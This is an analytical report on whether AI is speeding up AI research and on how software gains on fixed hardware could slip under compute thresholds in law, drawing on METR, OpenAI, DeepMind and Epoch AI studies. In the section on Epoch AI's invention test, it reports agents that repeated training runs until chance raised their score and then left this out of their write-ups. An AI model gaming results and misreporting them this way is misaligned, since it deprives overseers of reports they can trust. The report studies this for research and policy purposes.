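The worked example assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency also doubles the amount of research that AI does. A better model might really speed up research by much less than that, or by more. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, replace the assumption with quantities that a lab could measure. Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. They multiply three of them:

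- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort grows, and it plays the same role as r.
- The response of research effort to capability is how much more research gets done when AI models improve.
- The response of capability to efficiency is how much AI models improve when algorithms do.

Acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1, but below 1 the effect of each improvement shrinks with every turn of the loop. Full automation doesn't guarantee self-sustaining acceleration, because the problems could get harder faster than AI improves, even if AI does all the research as well and as cheaply as people.

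Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition by measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks onto one scale. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and higher the more its capability exceeds the difficulty. The shared scale lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

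Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year, so they set the return to research at 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (the base of natural logarithms) raises the index by about 6.5 points, and doubling it raises the index by about 4.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the company would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

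The figure appears to be lower than 15 percent a point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Measured benefits to engineers at that time were close to zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9 percent a point, while 15 percent a point would have meant more than a ninefold gain.

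Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is self-reported and because research as a whole speeds up less than engineers' tasks do. That makes the 9 percent seem too high as well. But the 9 percent is an average over a period in which the benefits were rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The estimate also stops at Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

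The 15 percent threshold also depends heavily on the pace of algorithmic progress. With the tenfold estimate instead of the threefold one, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent would be enough. With a pace of 2.5-fold, the threshold rises to 18 percent. Research inputs may also be growing faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to in-house coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

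So the calibration is weak evidence that progress was not yet self-sustaining in mid-2026, and weaker evidence about how close it was. It is also consistent with large gains. At 9 percent a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by about half. If that rate held, the return to research were 1, and the first doubling took four months, a lab with no new chips or staff would reach a 32-fold efficiency gain in about 40 months.

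The product can also rise above 1 for a while and fall back. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others, especially where it is easy to check whether a change worked. Suppose two steps each account for half the compute used to train a model, and AI research cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth. The total falls to 55 percent, a 1.8-fold gain, and no further work on that step can take the gain past twofold. Early tests show this pattern. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, AI agents found cheap improvements at first, then stalled once spending reached a few thousand dollars per attempt.

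A short burst like this may be hard to recognise while it is happening. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold of 1 from a different model and finds that fast progress is weak evidence of having crossed it. More staff and chips can produce fast progress even when the self-improvement loop is fading, and progress can look ordinary for some time after the loop crosses the threshold.

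Burtsev's model also includes the delay between an improvement and the better research model it makes possible. If each improvement leads to another 1.2 times as large and the delay is three months, an extra gain takes at least 11 months to double, however many researchers the lab runs. When labs learn from each other, the field can accelerate even if no lab would alone.

### If experiments run short

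A fixed cluster limits experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and by Denain and Wu's estimates, experiments already take most of a lab's research compute. A million AI researchers without compute for experiments might achieve little more than a thousand would. This is the main objection to the idea that software alone could carry a lab far, and it is why some proposals would cap experimental compute.

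The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' wages double compared with the price of chips. A lab with an elasticity of 2 would use four times as much compute per researcher as before. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would use 1.4 times as much, and at zero it would not change the mix. Economists call two inputs substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

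The next table applies this to a lab that adds AI researchers but no chips. It uses a standard economic formula that weights labour and compute equally, as Davidson does in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The entries show how many times faster research goes.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
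|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

If compute and labour are complements, a fixed cluster caps the speed of research however many AI researchers it runs. Once research nears that cap, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. An estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at about 0.7, which, applied to AI research, would cap it at around six times its current speed. For the first tenfold increase in labour, though, the elasticity makes only a modest difference.

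With an elasticity of exactly 1, research output has no cap, but limited compute can still prevent progress from accelerating. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider this case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), assuming that research output responds about twice as strongly to compute as to labour. Doubling the number of AI researchers on a fixed cluster then increases research effort by only about a quarter. This cuts the effective return to research by a factor of three, to below 1 on their figures.

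In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 data points, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated headcount, wages, compute and the cost of renting chips. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to staff.

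They analysed the data in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute as raw computation, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. They then allowed for the growing size of leading models by counting how many near-frontier experiments a lab could run. The elasticity was then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

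The difference arises because computation got cheaper while leading models got bigger. The price of a single operation fell sharply compared with wages, and labs bought so much more computation that its share of their spending rose, as happens when companies can replace one input with another. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive compared with wages, and labs still spent a larger share on those experiments, as if they could not do without them.

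Both results depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute. A later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about nine times the compute used for its final training runs. The error would affect the results only if the ratio changed over the years, since a constant error would cancel out. The assumption also keeps the number of frontier experiments a lab could run constant, so the result near zero mostly reflects changes in headcount, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong. The higher estimate falls to 0.89, just on the complements side, when they calculate chip prices differently.

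Whitfill and Wu show that runaway progress is possible if the elasticity is above 1, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, runaway progress requires ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The yearly estimates of algorithmic progress treat an improvement as a fixed multiplier, worth the same in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption and found that the most important gains depend on scale.

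The researchers started with a small modern Transformer, removed its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then took to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer, had reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate results gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes the researchers could not test, the total for small models was under a hundredfold. The 2024 Epoch AI study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

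Most of the missing progress appears in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of different sizes alongside LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced in language modelling. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They projected this trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated a 352-fold gain. A better way of dividing compute between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain in their reconstruction.

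Some of the progress that looked like a steady flow of new algorithms therefore came from a few old ones that gave larger gains as training runs grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. One example is a series of increasingly large models that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, which would be measured as no progress.

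This weakens the case for large gains on fixed hardware, but the 88 percent figure doesn't mean that a lab with a fixed cluster would lose 88 percent of its progress. A frontier lab already trains at a very large scale, so if it discovered something as good as the Transformer, it would immediately get the full benefit at that scale. It would lose the further growth in that benefit that comes with larger training runs. It might also miss some discoveries, because an algorithm that works well only in very large runs can look unremarkable in a small one.

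Gundlach and colleagues trained no model larger than 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and the reasoning models that came after 2023. It cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in initial training compute, but required much more inference.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, and suggest this was partly because labs expected more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. If labs' clusters stopped growing, labs would have reason to look for methods that get more out of runs of the same size, as many academic groups already do. That seems reasonable, though nobody knows how many such methods remain for a frontier lab to find.

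### Ways around a fixed cluster

Eth and Davidson's lower range for r already allows for the compute objection, but they think a lab could get around much of the problem. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same chips. AI researchers with plenty of time could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear. Some work needs little compute, such as improving prompts or scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

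A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs count, and that better algorithms don't provide more of those if the lab uses the savings to train more capable models. Davidson answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has therefore fallen over the past decade, but algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, though Gundlach and colleagues' results make it less convincing, because some of that steady progress may have come from the growth in training runs itself.

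Labs may also be able to learn what they need from small experiments. OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than noticing that an unfamiliar one will improve with scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as key to the debate.

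Davidson also doubts that elasticities from factory studies tell us much about AI research. Those studies measure what happens when a company hires somewhat more workers, usually over a short period and with the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two. Automated research could multiply labour many thousandfold, and the new researchers could also be smarter and faster. An economy usually gets better at combining its inputs over time, and AI researchers might reorganise a lab's work in weeks. He concludes that the elasticity for AI research most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which would put the cap at 32 times the current speed or higher. He bases this judgement on reasoning and conversations with researchers, and labels the work a rough note.

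Training time is a separate obstacle. If each new generation of model takes two months to train, the loop can't run faster than that. Eth and Davidson suggest that a lab could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and have a tenfold gain left for making the model better. Each generation would then be a smaller step, so training time would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it.

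Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. He counts only growth in effective training compute of at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. Forethought's estimate of roughly 50 percent, mentioned earlier, is for self-sustaining acceleration from software, with no minimum size.

A rule could fail long before progress reached that scale. If research could never go more than six times faster than today, as the manufacturing figure implies, a lab at that limit would achieve a 32-fold gain in a little over six months, taking the recent pace as threefold a year. If the limit were twice today's speed, the same gain would take about 19 months. Both times are underestimates, because ideas would get harder to find along the way and some of the recent pace came from growing clusters. Even so, with a compute bottleneck tight enough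 to rule out runaway progress, software gains could still cut the compute needed to train a model from 10^26 FLOP to well below every threshold now in force.

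## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

Economic models can show what would follow if AI made research several times faster, but not whether it has. In 2026 several organisations tried to measure this, some with access to a lab's internal records. The evidence for the premise that AI systems can produce large software gains quickly is now much stronger than it was a year ago, although none of it comes from a lab whose hardware had stopped growing.

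### Capability growth inside Anthropic

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an answer that a program or another model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

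The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR included unreleased models and dated each by the day most Anthropic employees could use it. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

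The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The result also depends on which Anthropic models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that an earlier estimate of about 1.7, from one of the company's model reports, rose to 1.9 when newer unreleased models were added. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter dprkay redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. The points then fitted a one-time jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data are still evidence against a jump with no lasting change in pace.

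METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current increase in the pace of progress. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, so the 80 percent estimate deserves less weight than the finding that progress sped up.

### What the compute finding rules out

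METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. More hardware may still have contributed to Anthropic's gains, because METR ruled out only a change in the growth rate of training compute, not the growth itself. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending was still growing about fourfold a year.

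Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a lab used to gain four doublings of effective compute a year, two from larger training runs and two from better algorithms. If it now gains eight a year and larger runs still supply two, better algorithms must supply the other six. That is three times as many as before, although the total has only doubled.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) similarly estimates that algorithmic progress must have sped up about 2.5 to 3 times for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

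If the lab in the example now stopped adding chips, it would lose the two doublings from larger training runs and keep at most six, which is still 1.5 times its old total. It would probably keep fewer, because some of the algorithmic gains came from experiments and AI agents running on newly added chips. METR's public findings aren't enough to determine how many fewer.

METR also found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back, according to the Associated Press story by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company that is quickly adding chips is less likely to run short of compute for experiments, so this finding is only weak evidence about a lab that adds none.

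### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how Anthropic intends to handle dangerous capabilities. In Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, two conditions must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
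- The cause is plausibly AI's automation of research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall figure above 2x plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97x.

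In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in a stock-market filing published the same week that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

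METR's central estimate supports Cotra's reading. A doubling that is mostly due to AI appears to satisfy both conditions, and her summary doesn't require AI to account for all of it. But the lower estimates of 1.1 and 1.4 would not be enough, and the fastest sustained rate in the past could be higher than the average METR used for comparison. Anthropic has plausibly crossed the threshold, but the public evidence can't confirm it. A threshold of exactly 2 is also hard to apply when reasonable analyses of the same scores range from 1.1 to 2.9.

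### Another explanation for the jump

Scores on the public version of Epoch AI's index suggest a different cause. The writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with posts continuing into 2026) that the top score among all developers' models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when companies were introducing reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The trend was roughly straight before and after that change.

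Most of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate until late 2025, when their trend also became about twice as steep. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's later one had the same cause.

This is a serious alternative, and it would fit the lower estimate METR gets when it includes all developers. It is also partly compatible with METR's account, since METR thinks causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025. The two explanations differ more about 2026, for which METR saw evidence that outsiders can't examine.

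If Anthropic's scores jumped because of a new training method, the scores should settle into a steady rise. If AI's growing contribution is driving the gains, the rise should keep getting steeper, at least until compute or good ideas run short. Another year of scores would help distinguish these explanations, especially if Anthropic's compute keeps growing at about the same rate.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

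Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are far higher than any estimate of how much it speeds up a lab's overall progress. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Even if the answers were accurate, they would be compatible with a lab that progresses only twice as fast. Cotra explains why:

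1. Researchers improve algorithms but don't supply the growth in training compute, so algorithmic progress must speed up by more than the lab's overall progress. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.
2. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the lab needs still more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate is 10 times.

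The answer depends heavily on the second step. If compute matters twice as much as labour, as Ho and Whitfill assumed, labour would have to increase by a factor of 8 to 27 (the cubes of 2 and 3), even before easy ideas run out.

Staff surveys also have weaknesses. In a May 2026 review, METR criticised the survey Anthropic had used in a February risk report. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

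Code output is easier to count but also hard to interpret. *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa infers that researchers' effective output may have more than doubled. But he notes that coding is only part of the job, and the calculation assumes that the newer code is as good and as concise as the old.

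Controlled experiments should be more reliable, but they have become harder to run. In February 2026, METR reported that many developers were refusing to join its trials because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most from AI may be the most likely to refuse, which would make AI look less helpful than it is. METR also found it hard to measure how long developers spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

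A newer design avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. In the pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The result covers one narrow task and compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure the total effect of AI. But the method suits the fixed-hardware question, because an evaluator could also give every participant the same number of GPU-hours.

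### Agents at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI tracks how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. It published the results in *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models.

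A 46 percent success rate would have a limited effect on its own. If agents took over 46 percent of a researcher's work and the other 54 percent took as long as before, the researcher would finish about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because agents also help with tasks they can't complete alone, or smaller, because people have to check what agents produce.

In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said it had used an AI classifier to judge whether each task in its data up to July succeeded, and had left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. This could inflate the success rates if the outcomes of hard tasks are more often uncertain. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

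The same report shows how much extra compute the agents use. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in OpenAI's research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the November report put the median at $2,400, and some researchers used up to $23,000.

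The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly. These figures therefore don't show how much of the increase came from better agents and how much from more compute. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than such measures suggest, because the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks.

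By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up from AI and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

The share of Google's code changes with heavy AI involvement nevertheless rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research progress, since at Google it doubled while the capability trend stayed the same.

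In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here includes AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI can contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster than before, so his remark is not necessarily a reversal. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more research effort to keep the same pace, and AI may now supply much of that effort. Progress may also have sped up after October. However, an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, so Kavukcuoglu was not describing progress on fixed hardware.

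### Inventing a method without help

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether AI could do a whole piece of research on its own. The agents had to invent a way to improve a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Two of the models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

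Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Epoch AI put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both agents also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

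Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, appeared to know about SDPO from their training data. They still did not fully match it, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult for them.

This study is closer to a fixed-hardware test than the others, because each agent had a set amount of compute. But 3,000 GPU-hours is a small amount. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips could provide it in less than two minutes, and could make 800 such attempts a day. A lab might therefore benefit even if only a few attempts succeeded, as long as it could recognise the good ones with little effort. That would probably be hard, because the misleading write-ups mean that people would have to check each result carefully.

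Epoch AI found a similar gap between benchmark scores and ordinary work when it gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models tasks from its own staff's work (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, 2026). None of the six met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index.

### How the results fit together

The results look contradictory mainly because they measure different things.

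| Study | What it measured | Result | What it held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic | Growth in benchmark scores, including unreleased models | About 1.9 times the earlier rate | Nothing, though faster growth in training compute was not the cause |
| METR, pilot | Time for people with AI to reach a given result | 1.8 times as fast with the newer model | The task and the limit on people's time |
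| OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed without help | 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks | The estimated length of the tasks |
| Google DeepMind | Growth in its internal capability index | No significant speed-up | Nothing |
| Owen and Bye | Ability of agents to invent a training method | At best 15 percent of the human method's gain | The task and the GPU-hours |
| Epoch AI's index | Best scores from any developer | Trend about twice as steep from 2024 | Nothing |

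An AI that can't invent a good training method can still be very useful to someone who has an idea for one. An Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, which is consistent with Epoch AI's test.

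OpenAI's success rates can also rise more easily than a lab's overall progress. Researchers mostly give agents well-defined work, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents wrote. An agent that monitors a training run saves a researcher time but doesn't shorten the run.

The results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are harder to reconcile, because both concern growth in a capability index. The companies may differ in how much their researchers use AI or in when they adopted new training methods, and the indexes may contain different benchmarks. The real difference could also be small, because the measurements are noisy and the bottom of METR's range, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from no acceleration.

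AI is probably speeding up software progress at one or more leading labs, and a doubling of the pace at Anthropic is a reasonable central estimate. That would matter for compute rules, because a doubled pace could bring training runs below the current thresholds in under two years. But the studies don't show how much of that pace a lab could maintain if its cluster stopped growing.

### Measurements that would show progress on fixed hardware

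The most direct measure is capability gained per unit of total compute. The total should include compute for experiments, final training runs and internal use of AI agents, because a lab could otherwise make its research look more efficient by moving work into a category that isn't counted.

On Epoch AI's index, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. A lab that never improved its algorithms would have to double its training compute for each gain of that size, so its points per FLOP would keep falling. A fall in points per FLOP therefore doesn't show that software progress has stopped. The useful comparison is between a lab's actual gain and the gain its extra compute would have produced with last year's methods. If total compute stays level, that expected gain is zero and the whole improvement comes from software, staff or data.

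A lab could get cleaner evidence by training a new model from scratch every quarter with the same amount of compute and its latest methods. With 10^24 FLOP, each run would take about 7 hours on the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example and cost around $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Some algorithms help more in large runs, so the lab should repeat the test occasionally with 10^25 FLOP, which would take about three days. It should also count the compute used to generate synthetic data, or the newer models might have a hidden advantage.

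The table is a checklist for an evaluator or regulator.

| Measurement | Sign of progress on fixed hardware | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained per unit of total compute | Larger gains than the added compute would explain | Rough estimates of total compute, and scores for released models only |
| Scores from training runs of a fixed size | Scores rise with no increase in FLOP | Usually nothing, unless the lab publishes them |
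| Compute needed to match last year's model | The amount falls | Estimates, mainly for open models |
| Scores with a fixed inference budget per question | Scores rise without longer reasoning | Yes, for released models that report their token use |
| Useful improvements per GPU-hour of experiments | The number rises while experimental compute stays level | No |
| Research by people randomly assigned older or newer AI, with equal GPU-hours | The newer AI leads to better results | Yes, for released models |
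| Rediscovery of a human method by agents with fixed GPU-hours | Agents recover more of the gain | Yes, for released models that have not seen the answer |
| Time between new models entering internal use | The gap shortens while compute stays level | No, only release dates |

No single measure is enough to show whether AI is speeding up AI research. Scores from fixed-size training runs show whether a lab's methods have improved, but not whether AI or people improved them. Randomised trials can show what AI contributed, but only on the tasks in the trial. A lab that reported both, along with its total compute, would provide much better evidence than any study published so far.

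Outsiders can run several of these tests themselves, but only on models they can use. A lab may use its best research model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. The tests also go out of date. InnovationEval, Epoch AI's invention test, needed a method that the models had never seen, but newer models had already learned about SDPO, the method it used, by the time Epoch AI published its results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving but becoming harder to measure.

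## Repairing the trigger

Regulators today would learn of a sudden gain from software mainly through a large new training run, a release or a periodic filing, and a lab can improve a great deal between those events. Lawmakers could change what triggers a rule, with options ranging from a new threshold in an existing statute to a regime that controls where companies keep their chips and what their researchers may work on. A useful test for each option is the earlier example of a lab with 100,000 H100s that buys no hardware for six months and improves its models anyway.

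### Lowering the training threshold

The smallest repair is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now will take 10^26 / g^t after t years. A threshold meant to cover that capability has to fall at the same rate. The table uses two of the earlier estimates of yearly efficiency gains, threefold for initial training and tenfold for the whole development process. It also shows how many H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, would be needed to reach each threshold in 90 days.

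| Years from now | Threshold, 3-fold a year | H100s to reach it in 90 days | Threshold, 10-fold a year | H100s to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 11,000 | 10^25 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 10^24 | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 10^23 | 32 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 130 | 10^21 | Less than 1 |

The threshold would have to fall by about 9 percent a month in the slower case and 17 percent in the faster one. The faster case is plausible. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise ninefold a year instead of threefold.

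A falling threshold would cover a lab that uses better methods to train a smaller model from scratch. If California's threshold fell to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, it would cover the earlier example of such a model, which was trained with 5 × 10^25. A lower threshold would not affect the example lab's weekly retraining, because its model is already above every threshold. It also would not cover research agents or longer reasoning. The change would therefore affect companies just behind the frontier more than the leading lab.

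Someone also has to choose the new threshold. According to Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its thresholds and names algorithmic and hardware efficiency as reasons, while California requires only a yearly reassessment. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU Act contains no formula for the adjustment. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest one in which officials would adjust the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than the previous best. They would leave a safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

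Ho and colleagues have already made such measurements by sorting models into bands of similar capability and looking in each band for models that used less training compute than any before them. The method needs training compute figures, which many developers keep private, and it leaves out unreleased models. If software is driving the gains in capability, the public evidence for lowering the threshold could therefore arrive after those gains.

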